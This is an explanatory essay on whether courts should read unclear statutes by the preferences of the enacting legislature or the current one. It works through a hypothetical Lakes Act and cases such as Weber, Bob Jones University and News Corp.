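# Whose Preferences Should Govern an Unclear Statute: The Legislature That Enacted It or the One Now Sitting?

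## Why does it matter which legislature an interpreter follows?

Statutory interpretation means deciding what a statute, a written law passed by a legislature, requires in a particular case. Judges do this when they settle lawsuits, and officials in government agencies do it, perhaps more often, whenever they apply a statute to a person or a business. The words are usually plain enough. When they are not, the interpreter may want to know what the legislature would want, but an old statute involves two legislatures, which may want different things. The *enacting legislature* consists of the political actors whose agreement made the statute law, including a president or governor who can veto bills. The *current legislature* consists of the political actors who could make law at the time of the interpretation.

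The interpreter's choice tends to have a lasting effect. A court's reading governs until the legislature replaces it with a new statute. In *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge (2002) observes that legislatures generally pay so little attention to decisions filling gaps in statutes that those decisions stand for decades.

### How careful reading runs out

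Most of the argument described here has taken place in the United States, where a federal statute begins as a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate. A committee in charge of the subject studies the bill and can usually block it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. So a bill's supporters need the consent of several groups, and they often get it by softening a phrase or leaving a hard point undecided.

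Compromise is only one source of unclear law. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) opens with a hypothetical law that lawyers often debate, "No vehicles in the park." It is unclear whether this law bars a bicycle, an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. Legislators write in general terms because they cannot foresee every case, and sometimes because they mean to leave the details to an agency. Elhauge adds that some points interest legislators too little for them to spend time resolving.

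Suppose Congress passes a Lakes Act in 1970 that says, "No business may discharge organic waste into a public lake." A paper mill pumps its waste into a pond on its own land, and the waste slowly seeps through the soil into the public lake next door. The Act does not make clear whether the mill, whose pipe ends at the pond, is discharging waste into the lake.

In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) takes an imaginary judge through several ways of looking for an answer. She begins with the text and a dictionary from about the time of enactment. Then she reads the legislative history, which consists of committee reports and speeches about the bill. For the Lakes Act, she might find one senator promising clean water and another assuring the mills that they have nothing to fear. Next she turns to the canons of construction, the courts' traditional presumptions about how to read statutes,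 but some of these conflict. Under one canon, a statute that lists certain applications excludes all others, while under a rival canon it also covers unlisted applications that serve the same purpose. She is left with a few plausible readings and no legal ground for choosing among them, but she still has to decide the case. Elhauge expects this situation to be especially common at the Supreme Court, because it picks cases on which the lower courts have split.

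### Whose agent is the judge?

American judges mostly think of themselves as *faithful agents* of the legislature, who carry out its choices rather than substitute their own. (Elhauge calls this role "honest agent".) The Congressional Research Service cites Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which shows how the role can conflict with a judge's own policy preferences. Burger wrote that he would be inclined to vote for the majority's result if he were a member of Congress, but he refused to join it as a judge because he thought the statute's words ruled it out.

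Judges who accept this role still disagree about how to find out what the legislature chose. Textualists ask what a reasonable reader would have taken the enacted words to mean. Intentionalists ask what the legislators themselves meant by those words. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve by passing the statute, and choose the reading that serves that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* includes all three among the leading theories. Jeffrey Pojanowski's *Reading Statutes in the Common Law Tradition* (2015) describes the contrast between textualists and intentionalists as roughly one between the reader's meaning and the speaker's meaning.

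A textualist deciding the mill's case would ask whether an ordinary speaker in 1970 would have called seepage from a pond a discharge "into" the lake. An intentionalist would look for signs that members of Congress had ponds in mind. A purposivist would ask whether a law for cleaning up lakes makes much sense if it leaves out the ponds. All three look back to 1970, and any of them can finish the search, as Elhauge's judge did, without an answer.

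Many scholars think that faithful agency also ends once a statute's instructions are unclear, because the judge has nothing left to obey and must choose whichever reading she thinks best. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whom Elhauge quotes, presents this as a point of logic that holds whether or not judges are wise. Elhauge disagrees and cites contract law as evidence.

If a contract for the sale of goods doesn't specify when the buyer must pay, courts hold that payment is due on delivery. The buyer and seller may never have thought about timing, but courts apply this rule because most people who make such contracts would want it. Those who want something else can write it into their contract. Lawyers call this a default rule, and it lets a judge fill the gap without relying on her own preference. A *statutory default rule* would similarly settle what a statute requires when ordinary interpretation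 leaves its meaning unclear, and the legislature could displace the rule by writing clearly. The canons of statutory interpretation already work somewhat like this. The Congressional Research Service notes in a short brief that Congress can draft a statute to displace the presumptions behind the canons, although disputes about them can make it hard for Congress to know when one will apply.

The contract example refutes the claim about logic, but it doesn't settle whether judges should treat statutes this way. Statutes differ from contracts, as Elhauge points out. Two businesses usually both want the terms that make their deal worth the most, because they can adjust the price to compensate whichever one gives something up. Legislators have no such common goal. Much of politics is about whether to give up some wealth for something else, such as a clean lake, so a court has to ask what a particular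 legislature would have wanted rather than assume it would have agreed to the most efficient reading.

A court that wants to fill the gap in the Lakes Act as the parties would have wished must first decide who the parties are. This question hardly arises with contracts, since people are not normally bound by old contracts they never made, but it always arises with statutes, because the law in force at any moment consists mainly of statutes that earlier legislatures passed. Few of the people who now swim in the lake or run the mill had any say in 1970.

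### What changes after enactment

Time alone does not make the two legislatures disagree. The facts, the language, or what people want from politics may have changed since 1970, and these changes have quite different consequences for the interpreter.

Suppose the water table has risen, and waste that used to take fifty years to reach the lake now gets there in a month. An interpreter who is entirely loyal to the Congress of 1970 may have to change her answer, because a coalition that would have tolerated slow contamination might not have tolerated contamination this fast. She is still applying that Congress's priorities, but to new facts. Elhauge treats this kind of updating as a way of satisfying the enacting legislature, and it doesn't require her to consult the current one.

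Now suppose that the language has changed. The legislators of 1970 used "organic waste" as a chemist would, for any waste made of carbon compounds, including industrial solvents. Many people today take the phrase to mean food scraps, such as vegetable peelings. If a court read the statute in this newer sense, a factory could pour solvent into the lake even though neither legislature had decided to allow it. The interpreter needs an old dictionary to see what the phrase meant in 1970, but she does not need to choose between the two legislatures, since neither voted to change its meaning.

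In the final case, the water table and the dictionary have not changed since 1970, and neither have the mill, the pond or the rate of seepage. The 1970 bill needed the votes of members from mill towns, who would have voted down any version that closed the ponds. Tourism has since replaced paper as the main employer in those districts, although this one mill remains, and a bill against seepage would now pass both chambers and be signed by the president. The two legislatures would agree about what is happening to the lake but disagree about whether the jobs at the mill are worth the seepage. The mill keeps its pond if the court follows the enacting legislature and loses it if the court follows the current one. Of the three changes, only this one directly forces the court to choose between the two legislatures.

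Real disputes are rarely so clear, because new facts often change what people want, and a judge who prefers the current legislature's answer may be tempted to describe a change of preference as a change of fact. One way to check is to imagine telling the coalition of 1970 everything people know about the lake today. The disagreement is factual if its members would have changed their minds, and political if they would have voted as before.

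### What counts as a legislature's preference

Saying that a legislature "would want" something is imprecise, so Elhauge uses his own term, *enactable preferences*, for the political preferences that would become law if the legislative process considered and resolved the issue. Congress need not have seepage on its agenda, or ever have discussed it. The interpreter has to estimate what law would result if Congress took up the question.

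The definition excludes several things that people might confuse with a legislature's will. One is majority support, whether among voters or legislators. Suppose that polls show seven in ten voters oppose the ponds, and 240 of the 435 members of the House agree with them. A ban is still not an enactable preference if the president would veto it and two-thirds of each chamber would not vote to override, or if members of a key committee would block the bill. The definition also excludes legislators' private aims. A senator might secretly hope that the mill wins in court so that he can campaign against the ruling, but he could hardly get that hope enacted. An enactable preference may even be nobody's first choice, such as a ban on new ponds with a fifteen-year grace period for old ones.

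The same test applies to the enacting legislature. Its preference about seepage is whatever rule could have become law in 1970, when the members from the mill towns were still in office. If a sponsor wanted to close every pond, her preference counts only to the extent that she could have got it enacted.

This means accepting the legislative process with its biases. The Senate gives people in small states more weight than their numbers would, and Elhauge counts their preferences at that weight. Critics think judges should instead correct for the undue influence of organised interests. He replies that if this influence justified disregarding enactable preferences when a statute is unclear, it would equally justify disregarding them when the statute is clear, and few people would go that far. The reply has force, but a clear statute has actually been passed and signed, whereas an enactable preference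 is someone's estimate of what would pass, so a person could respect the vote while distrusting the estimate. A divided legislature may also have no single preference to estimate.

### The competing answers

A court could decide the mill's case by its best estimate of what the Congress of 1970 would have enacted about seepage. It could instead ask what today's Congress would enact. Elhauge favors this rule wherever official acts reliably show the answer, on the surprising ground that the enacting legislature would itself have chosen it. A court could also look to present public values, including values that no legislature could turn into law. The legal scholar William Eskridge gives these weight in his theory of dynamic statutory interpretation, which holds that the interpretation of a statute does and should change with its social, legal and political setting. As Pojanowski describes them,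 both Eskridge and Guido Calabresi, a judge and former law professor, would let courts update statutes that conflict with such values, or treat those statutes as obsolete. Finally, the judge could rely on her own view of which reading is best, which Elhauge regards as the dominant answer in American law schools. The mill would keep its pond under the first approach and lose it under the second. Under the other two, the result would depend heavily on the judge.

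## What is the case for following the enacting legislature?

An interpreter who follows the enacting legislature would let the mill keep its pond because the Congress of 1970 would not have closed it, whatever today's Congress thinks. Defenders of this approach make four main claims. Only the enacting coalition went through the steps that turn a proposal into law. Courts should honor the bargain its members struck. People deserve to be judged by rules they could have read before they acted. And a judge who must follow a fixed set of preferences has less room to impose her own politics. These claims are persuasive when a statute is clear, but it is harder to say how persuasive they are when it is unclear.

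### Enacted words or reconstructed wishes

Textualists follow the words the legislature enacted, as readers understood them at the time. In the 1980s, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a different way to be faithful to the enacting legislature, which he called *imaginative reconstruction*. The judge puts herself in the place of the enacting legislators and works out how they would have wanted the statute to apply to a case they did not foresee. Under the enactor-preferences default rule, a judge asks nearly the same question, but only after ordinary interpretation has failed.

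The two approaches can lead to different results. In a variation on the Lakes Act story, no one in 1970 would have called slow seepage a discharge "into" a lake, but the members from mill towns wanted to protect the ponds only because engineers had assured them that nothing would leak out. A textualist would rule for the mill, while Posner's judge would probably rule against it, since those members would have voted differently if they had known about the leaks.

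Posner later compared the judge to a lieutenant whose radio is dead and who meets something on the battlefield that his orders did not anticipate. The lieutenant should do what he can to make the operation succeed. The law professor Anthony D'Amato (1996), in *The Injustice of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, objects that an army serves one side, while a statute's supporters and opponents are all citizens of the same country, so the judge has no single enterprise to advance. The comparison also poses a problem for those who favor the enacting legislature, because if headquarters had changed commanders since the radio failed, a good lieutenant would presumably try to guess what the new commander wanted.

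Strauss points out in *The Common Law and Statutes* that textualists, purposivists and intentionalists can each look either to the time of enactment or to the present. A textualist could, for example, ask how a reader today would understand the words. The case for the enactment date therefore needs reasons beyond those for choosing one of these methods.

### Only the enacting coalition made law

Article I of the US Constitution gives the force of law only to a text that has gone through both chambers and then to the president. D'Amato concludes that Congress enacts words, not policies, purposes or motives. Justice Anthony Kennedy made a similar argument in a 1989 opinion that Strauss describes. The Supreme Court repeated in *Loper Bright* (2024) that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it.

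Today's Congress might well ban the ponds if it considered the question, but it has not banned them. The senators who would vote for a ban have not had to defend it in debate, trade anything for it, or answer for it at an election. If a court closes the pond because those senators would probably vote for a ban, they get the law without having done any of this.

But the Congress of 1970 did not vote on seepage either. If only enacted words have authority, then what that Congress would have done about ponds has no more legal force than what today's Congress would do. So when the enacted words don't settle a question, the argument from authority counts equally against imaginative reconstruction and against following the current legislature.

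D'Amato accepts this result. He thinks a judge should not try to resolve an ambiguity on the legislature's behalf, and a party who relies on an ambiguous statute should have a harder time winning. If a neighbor sued under the Lakes Act, the mill would probably keep its pond. But this is a default rule too, and Congress never voted for it.

Strauss raises a different problem. American courts treat their earlier readings of a statute as binding, even when later judges suspect they were wrong. Neither chamber passed those readings, yet almost nobody proposes to ignore them. Strauss concludes that this practice is inconsistent with the view that judges may look only for what a statute meant when it passed. A defender of that view could answer that courts follow mistaken precedents for the sake of stability, and that this doesn't permit judges to depart from the enactors' meaning in a new case.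 That answer seems right, but a defender who gives it concedes that courts may sometimes put other values ahead of the enactors' meaning.

Some textualists also appeal to history, arguing that the founding generation understood the Constitution's separation of powers to confine judges to the enacted text. Basile (2026) surveys the dispute over this claim in *Old Textualism, New Juristocracy*. The legal scholar John Manning argues that the "judicial power" in the Constitution did not include the power English judges once had to adjust a statute to fit its purpose. John Yoo finds that the early Supreme Court under John Marshall put the text first but kept some flexibility through the canons of interpretation.

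On the other side, Eskridge finds that early judges were willing to stretch or narrow a statute's words to serve its spirit and certain fundamental values. The historian Farah Peterson argues that state judges from the late 1790s to the early 1820s saw themselves as partners of the legislature, responsible for a statute's coherence and justice and sometimes even its policy. Most recently, Saikrishna Prakash has documented that courts and executive officials of the period relied widely on a law's spirit, which he says could prevail over its letter. Basile finds that writers first developed text-centered theories between the 1830s and the 1850s, decades after the founding.

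This work makes it hard to argue that the founders took modern textualism for granted, but it offers much less support for following the current legislature. A judge who preferred a law's spirit to its letter could still be fully loyal to the legislature that enacted it, because the spirit was often that legislature's purpose. The judges Peterson describes went further by sharing responsibility for a statute's policy, but that is different from asking what the sitting legislature would enact.

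### Keeping the bargain

D'Amato describes legislation as a pushme-pullyou, after the animal in *Doctor Dolittle* with a head at each end. His example is the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which protects people with disabilities from discrimination. He imagines doctors' lobbyists pushing for wider coverage and manufacturers' lobbyists pushing for narrower coverage, until the text settles exactly where the two forces balance. A court that later widens the coverage in the name of the Act's policy gives the doctors something they failed to win. He compares this to a court adding a billion dollars to the budget for a fighter plane on the ground that Congress favored a strong defense.

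That argument concerns fairness to the losing side. In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), written before Posner became a judge, Landes and Posner had earlier given an economic account of why legislators themselves might want courts to keep old bargains. They assume that interest groups buy laws with campaign contributions, votes and promises of future favors. A group will offer more for a law that lasts, but the legislature that passes the law cannot stop later legislatures from repealing it.

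Part of the solution is that repeal is slow and difficult, since a repealing bill has to clear the same hurdles as any other. But this protects the buyer only if the courts are independent. Suppose dairy farmers obtain a tax on margarine, and the next year the margarine producers make Congress a better offer. Even if Congress fails to pass a repeal, judges who do what the current Congress wants can refuse to enforce the tax, and the farmers lose it without a vote. Outright refusal would be unusual, but judges could do much the same thing quietly by reading the tax's unclear provisions in the producers' favor.

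To see how much durability is worth, suppose the tax brings the farmers $10 million in each term of Congress. If it will last only for the present term, when judges and legislators agree, the farmers will pay at most $10 million for it. Now suppose it can last ten terms, the interest rate is 10 percent a term, and independent judges have a 20 percent chance of nullifying it each term. If *B* is the benefit per term, *p* the chance of nullification and *r* the interest rate, the benefit in term *t* is worth *B*(1 − *p*)^*t* / (1 + *r*)^(*t* − 1) today. This comes to $8 million for the first term, about $5.8 million for the second and $4.2 million for the third. All ten terms are worth about $28 million.

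This matches Landes and Posner's result that the durable law is worth 2.8 to 2.9 times as much as the short-lived one. The ratio ranges from 1.7 to 9 across the interest rates and risks they try. Durability stops being an advantage only when the chance of nullification reaches 45 to 50 percent in every period. So legislators who sell laws can gain from independent courts even if those courts are quite unreliable, as long as judges usually enforce the original deal.

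The model explains why such an arrangement might exist, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is good. It predicts that durable laws lead to more special-interest legislation, because some laws not worth buying for one term become worth buying for ten. A reader who dislikes the margarine tax may think judges should make such purchases less secure. The argument is stronger for compromises that people have more reason to respect. Members from mill towns might have agreed to clean up the lake only because they trusted courts to leave the ponds alone, and without that trust there might have been no Lakes Act.

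It is also unclear why judges would cooperate. Landes and Posner admit that judges with life tenure owe nothing to the Congress that passed a law, and they leave open what determines judges' decisions. They suggest that politicians are reluctant to attack predictable courts because everyone benefits from them, and that judges therefore protect their independence by enforcing old deals. In *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains* (1994), Boudreaux and Pritchard object that this ignores collective-action problems among both legislators and judges. A senator who weakens the courts to win one fight gets the whole benefit and bears only a small part of the harm, and the same is true of a judge who bends one statute. Landes and Posner did find that the Supreme Court struck down only 97 acts of Congress, in whole or in part, between 1789 and 1972,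 or about one per Congress. As they recognize, that count is weak evidence of how often judges undid a bargain by interpretation. Elhauge also challenges the model, arguing that legislators would give up some control over future readings of their own statutes in return for influence over older ones now.

Sometimes the enactors made no bargain on the disputed point. D'Amato describes provisions that both sides deliberately leave ambiguous because each believes it has an even chance of persuading a court later. The two sides have agreed to take their chances in court, so the court breaks no promise whichever reading it picks. The same is true if nobody in 1970 thought about ponds. The bargain argument is strongest when the enactors did reach an understanding about the disputed point, even if they expressed it badly.

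### Rules that people can know in advance

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements that a system of rules must meet to count as law. Among other things, a government must publish its rules, keep them reasonably stable, avoid changing them retroactively and apply them as announced. British judges have a similar principle. *Statutory Interpretation (Collatory Case)* (2025), by the barrister Simon Hill, quotes a UK Supreme Court judgment explaining that citizens, with help from their advisers, should be able to rely on what they read in an Act of Parliament.

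D'Amato builds his charge of injustice on this idea. He imagines a client who asks her lawyer what a statute requires and is told that it depends on what the government's policy will be when the case reaches court, which judge hears it, and how strongly that judge believes in the policy. The client cannot plan, because a court may apply next year's policy to what she does today. D'Amato suggests that this amounts to unconstitutional ex post facto legislation, a law that punishes people for what they did before it existed. That claim goes too far, since US courts have long confined the constitutional ban on such laws to punishment, and the mill's case is a civil one. But the unfairness he describes does not depend on whether the practice is unconstitutional.

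D'Amato also compares dynamic interpretation to the work of Oswald Rothaug, a judge in Nazi Germany. A 1935 statute forbade sexual intercourse between Jews and non-Jewish Germans. In 1942 Rothaug held that caresses were enough to violate it and sentenced Leo Katzenberger, a Jewish landlord, to death. An American tribunal at Nuremberg later sentenced Rothaug to life in prison. D'Amato is right that Rothaug read the statute in light of government policy, but the regime that enacted it was still in power. Rothaug ignored the statute's words to serve the lawmakers who wrote them, so the case is a warning against zeal for any legislature's purposes, including the enacting legislature's.

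An unclear statute cannot give people much notice under any theory. Strauss gives the example of the Railway Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required railroads to buy expensive safety equipment. The Supreme Court did not settle central questions about what the Act required until 1904, by which time the railroads had largely finished buying the equipment. Their lawyers had to guess for eleven years, and those who guessed wrong would have been surprised whichever legislature the Court had followed.

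The mill can't find out what Congress would have done about seepage in 1970 any more easily than what it would do now. But the older preference has one advantage, since it can't change between the day the mill asks for advice and the day a court rules. A court that followed the current legislature could offer some of the same protection by applying a new reading only to later conduct, although courts do not normally decide cases that way.

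A concern for stability can also favor the current legislature. *The Divergence of Constitutional and Statutory Interpretation* (Stack 2004) explains that Eskridge considers the law stable when courts reach a reading that no other branch will overturn. By this measure, a reading that the current legislature dislikes is unstable, because the legislature may override it. This kind of stability helps people who want to know what the law will be in ten years. It does less for D'Amato's client, because an override usually changes the rules for the future, while a court's decision applies to what she has already done.

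Notice isn't always a reason to read a statute literally, either. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required the owners of mining claims to file papers each year "prior to December 31". Federal employees told the Lockes they could file as late as December 31, so they filed that day. The Supreme Court held that they were a day late. D'Amato insists on enacted words, but he thinks the Court was wrong, because any sensible reader would take the deadline to be the end of the year. Here he follows Fuller, who argued that nobody can understand a statute without some idea of its purpose.

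### A fixed target for judges

D'Amato imagines two judges who must apply the Rehabilitation Act according to the policy of 1996. One decides that the country wants a more caring government and expands the Act, while the other decides that the country wants a smaller government and cuts it back. Neither can prove the other wrong. But what the Congress of 1973 did will not change, and anyone can study the Act's text and the debates over it. If a judge misrepresents what that Congress did, her critics can point to the record.

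This argument works best against judges who appeal to present values in general terms. It is less effective against Elhauge's approach, because he would require official acts that show what could now become law. And although the enacting legislature's preferences are fixed, they don't restrain a judge much if she can't tell what they were. To reconstruct a vote that the Congress of 1970 never took, she has to decide who would have held out, what they would have accepted in exchange, and which speeches to believe. D'Amato himself thinks such speeches are full of posturing. In *Locke*, he notes, a judge could claim that Congress meant to give miners the whole year, or that it set a deliberate trap to get rid of as many claims as possible, and nothing in the record would settle it. Today's Congress may correct a judge who guesses wrongly about its preferences, but the Congress of 1970 can't.

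Textualists can answer that this is a reason to stick to the words. But Basile's history gives some reason to doubt that attention to the words makes judges modest. The nineteenth-century lawyers who first developed theories centered on the text wanted to expand judicial power. They presented interpretation as a technical science that judges were specially qualified to practice, and several used it to encourage courts to strike down legislation. Basile does not claim that textualism must have this effect, and he notes that some abolitionists of the period combined close attention to text with a preference for settling constitutional questions through politics. His evidence shows that textualists need not be modest about judicial power. When the words are unclear, a textualist judge must use her discretion like any other judge.

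### Applying old statutes to new things

Under the enactment-based approach, a statute can still apply to things that did not exist when it was enacted, so the common complaint that this approach leaves the law stuck in the past is mostly a misunderstanding. In 1968, England made it a crime to handle stolen goods. The offense covers stolen laptops, which nobody had then, because they fall within the unchanged meaning of "goods".

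British courts express this by saying that a statute is "always speaking". In passages Hill reproduces, the UK Supreme Court explains that judges should generally take account of changes since enactment in technology, science, social attitudes and the law, even if no one could have foreseen them. The exception is a provision whose words, context and purpose tie it to a historical meaning. A possible example is *The Longford* (1889), in which the court held that "action" in an old statute did not include a claim against a ship in the Admiralty Court, because the Admiralty Court was not one of the ordinary courts of law when the statute passed.

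The phrase began as drafting advice. In the 1840s George Coode urged drafters to write statutes in the present tense, reasoning that a law speaks constantly while it is in force. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, argues that judges have since used the phrase for several different questions, including whether a law still operates, whether its words keep their original meaning, and whether it covers something the enacting legislature did not foresee. Kelly also explains that British law justifies changes in meaning by presuming that the enacting Parliament intended to allow them, a presumption that fails if there is evidence that it did not. In theory, then, a judge who updates a statute is still obeying the Parliament that passed it.

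Some of the results are hard to reconcile with this theory. Under tenancy legislation dating from 1920, a member of a dead tenant's family could take over the home. The courts held that an unmarried partner did not count as family in 1949 but could in 1961, and that a same-sex partner could in 1994. The Parliament of 1920, if asked, would almost certainly have excluded same-sex couples, so imaginative reconstruction would lead to the opposite answer. The courts could claim to be loyal to the enactors only by supposing that Parliament had left the scope of the word "family" to later generations. They were following changes in society rather than asking what the Parliament of the day would enact.

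The UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2023) shows how far the always-speaking rule extends to technology. Britain charges value added tax on most goods and services, but the rate for newspapers is zero. News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, argued that the zero rate also covered the digital editions it sold between 2010 and 2016, and claimed back more than £35 million. The company lost in one tribunal, won in a higher one, and lost again in the Court of Appeal.

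News Corp had a good argument from purpose in *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v News Corporation UK & Ireland Ltd* (2023). The tribunal had found that the zero rate existed to promote literacy, spread knowledge and support informed public debate, and a newspaper serves those aims as well on a tablet as on paper. The judgment also records that one digital edition was an exact copy of the printed paper and that readers considered the digital and printed versions fundamentally the same.

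All five justices nevertheless ruled against the company. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows, writing for four of them, pointed out that the same purpose would cover a rolling online news service, which nobody could call a newspaper. European law also limited how far the justices could update the meaning of "newspaper". It required courts to read tax exemptions narrowly, and it had allowed Britain to keep its zero rates only for the categories that existed on December 31, 1975. At that time newspapers were printed, and a buyer could read the whole paper without a device. The justices thought a digital edition was different in kind because it was a service rather than a good.

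Lord Leggatt reached the same result by simpler reasoning, which Kelly prefers. He wrote that when a new invention appears, a court should ask only whether it falls within the words of the statute, read in light of their purpose. It makes no difference that digital editions did not exist when the exemption became law. He still concluded that they fell outside it, partly because courts must read tax exemptions strictly and partly because the way news reaches readers mattered to this exemption.

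By the time the Court ruled, the government had issued an order extending the zero rate to electronic newspapers from May 1, 2020. The justices accepted that the order governed later sales, and they decided the earlier sales by what "newspapers" had covered in 1975.

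## Does dynamic statutory interpretation follow the current legislature?

Dynamic statutory interpretation only partly follows the current legislature. William Eskridge thinks courts should consider what today's Congress wants, and he points out that Congress can replace a reading it dislikes. But he also wants judges to weigh changes in society and in the rest of the law, and he defends some readings that most legislators would vote against. In the Lakes Act case, a judge who accepted his theory would consider the fact that a ban on seepage could now pass, but she would not decide the case on that alone.

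### Text, history and evolution

Eskridge (1987), in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, started from the observation that American judges interpret the Constitution by looking at its words and history, but also at later decisions and the conditions of their own time. They treat old common-law precedents in much the same way. Under the leading theories, however, judges reading a statute were supposed to consider nothing that came after its enactment, and Eskridge saw no good reason for the difference.

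He asks the judge to look at a statute from three perspectives. The textual perspective covers the words and how they fit with the rest of the statute. The historical perspective covers what the enacting legislature expected and the compromises it made. The evolutive perspective covers what has happened since enactment, including later statutes, court decisions, agency rulings and changes in society.

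Text, history and evolution often support the same answer. When they conflict, a clear text normally decides the case, although Eskridge allows that a very unreasonable result, or strong evidence that the enactors expected something else, can cast doubt on words that looked clear. History has the most weight when the statute is recent and its enactors dealt with the disputed point, and evolution when the statute is old and general and the world around it has changed a great deal. Eskridge offers no formula for the hardest cases, in which a clear text or a well-documented bargain conflicts with strong present values.

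The Lakes Act is more than fifty years old and the word "into" is unclear, so the evolutive perspective should matter a lot. The judge would consider the growth of tourism and any later laws on pollution. But if the record shows that members from the mill towns agreed to the Act only because it spared the ponds, history favors the mill, and she must decide how much that bargain should still count. *The Location and Limits of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in Modern Judicial Reasoning*, a 2002 commentary on Eskridge's work, emphasizes that dynamic interpretation "fuses" old expectations with a present point of view rather than throwing them out as outdated. Elhauge's judge has a simpler task. She closes the pond if official acts reliably show that a ban could become law today.

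### Kaiser's training program

*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which Chief Justice Burger refused to vote for a result he would have favored as a legislator, shows how far the perspectives can diverge. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race in hiring or training. At Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, fewer than 2 percent of the skilled craft workers were black, compared with about 39 percent of the local workforce. In 1974 Kaiser and the steelworkers' union set up a training program and reserved half the places for black employees until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white employee, lost a place to black colleagues with less seniority and sued. The Supreme Court ruled against him five to two.

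The text seems to favor Weber, since Kaiser turned him away because of his race. Justice William Brennan, who wrote for the majority, found some support for Kaiser in another provision, which says that Title VII does not "require" employers to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. Brennan reasoned that Congress could have added that the law does not permit such treatment, but chose not to. This is a fair point about one provision, but it doesn't explain why the general ban on discrimination wouldn't apply.

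The legislative history is also a problem for the majority. Brennan argued that Congress passed the Act to open jobs to black workers, so it would be strange to read it as forbidding a voluntary plan with the same aim. But the bill's supporters had repeatedly assured doubtful colleagues that it would not lead to racial quotas, and Justice William Rehnquist reviewed those assurances at length in his dissent. An interpreter who wanted to uphold the bargain made in 1964 would have good reason to rule for Weber.

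Eskridge finds the best support for the decision in what happened after 1964. The Congress of that year wanted employers to ignore race and also wanted black workers to get better jobs. At the time these aims seemed compatible. By 1979 it was clear that ignoring race would not, by itself, quickly open the skilled trades to people whom employers and unions had long excluded.

The law had changed too. Eskridge and Frickey (1994), in *Law as Equilibrium*, explain that Title VII was originally aimed at intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, soon extended it to practices that hurt minorities without any intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court accepted that reading in 1971. An employer with almost no black craft workers therefore risked being sued by black employees if it did nothing and by white employees if it reserved places for black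 trainees.

None of this shows that the Congress of 1979 would have passed a law approving Kaiser's plan. Congress didn't override the decision upholding it, and when it rewrote parts of Title VII in 1991 it left lawful affirmative action alone. But Congress might also have let a decision for Weber stand, because a bill on either side would have met fierce opposition. The evolutive argument depends on what had happened to the labor market and to Title VII, so a judge could accept it without asking how Congress would vote.

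### A university's tax exemption

The current legislature is much more prominent in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). Federal tax law exempts organizations that operate for "religious, charitable, scientific" or "educational purposes", among others. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long granted the exemption to private schools whether or not they discriminated by race. It changed its policy in 1970 and later revoked the exemption of Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina that forbade interracial dating and marriage among its students. The university sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the IRS by eight votes to one.

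The university had the better case on the text alone. It was plainly both religious and educational, and the word "or" suggests that an organization needs only one qualifying purpose. Burger, writing for the majority, answered that the list of exempt purposes came from the common law of charity, under which a charity must serve the public and must not violate settled public policy.

The enactors' own expectations also favored the university. Congress first passed an exemption of this kind in 1894, when many states required segregated schools, and Burger conceded that nobody would then have thought such schools violated public policy. He concluded that contemporary standards must determine whether an organization benefits the public. Although the result would have surprised the enactors, one could describe his approach as loyal to them, on the theory that they used a concept whose content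 they expected to change. British courts say something similar about "family" in the tenancy cases.

Most of the argument for the IRS therefore came from later events. The Court had held segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, and Congress had banned racial discrimination in federally funded programs in 1964. After the IRS changed its policy, members of Congress introduced at least thirteen bills to reverse it, and none got out of committee. In 1976 Congress passed a law denying tax exemptions to social clubs that discriminate by race, and the committee reports mentioned the policy on schools with approval. Burger acknowledged that courts should usually give failed bills little weight, but he thought Congress had known too much about this dispute for its inaction to be accidental.

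Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, agreed that the country had a strong policy against racial discrimination in education. He thought Congress could deny the exemption but had not yet done so. This is the argument from enactment again, and it is stronger here than in the Lakes Act case because the exemption's wording is fairly clear.

The president's position makes it harder to say what the current legislature wanted. In 1982 the Reagan administration stopped defending the IRS, and the Court had to appoint an outside lawyer to argue the agency's side. After a public outcry, Reagan asked Congress for a statute that would deny tax exemptions to discriminatory schools. A judge trying to estimate what could become law would have had to decide which of these acts reflected the president's actual position. A judge following Eskridge's approach could give them less weight and give more to thirty years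 of change in civil rights law.

### Deference to two legislatures

Critics of Eskridge often appeal to *legislative supremacy*, the principle that courts must defer to the legislature on matters of policy. In his 1989 article *Spinning Legislative Supremacy*, Eskridge tried to use this principle to support his own view. According to the summary in Correia's *A Legislative Conception of Legislative Supremacy* (1992), he argued that the principle should include deference to the current legislature as well as the one that drafted the statute. This argument has some appeal. If courts should defer to legislators because voters can remove them, it is hard to see why courts should defer only to legislators whom voters can no longer remove.

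But deferring to both legislatures doesn't settle a case in which they disagree. The judge in the mill's case would owe deference to both the Congress of 1970 and today's Congress, so she would need another reason to choose between them.

In another article of the same year, *Public Values in Statutory Interpretation*, Eskridge looked for such reasons outside both legislatures. In a passage that Correia quotes, he described scholars who think courts are better than legislatures at discussing the values a community shares. These scholars argue that legislatures are usually too paralyzed to act, and tend to produce weak compromises or favors for special interests when they do. Judges, they say, are more independent and have to give reasons for their decisions. This view is hard to reconcile with deference to the current legislature because it treats legislators' choices as something for courts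 to improve.

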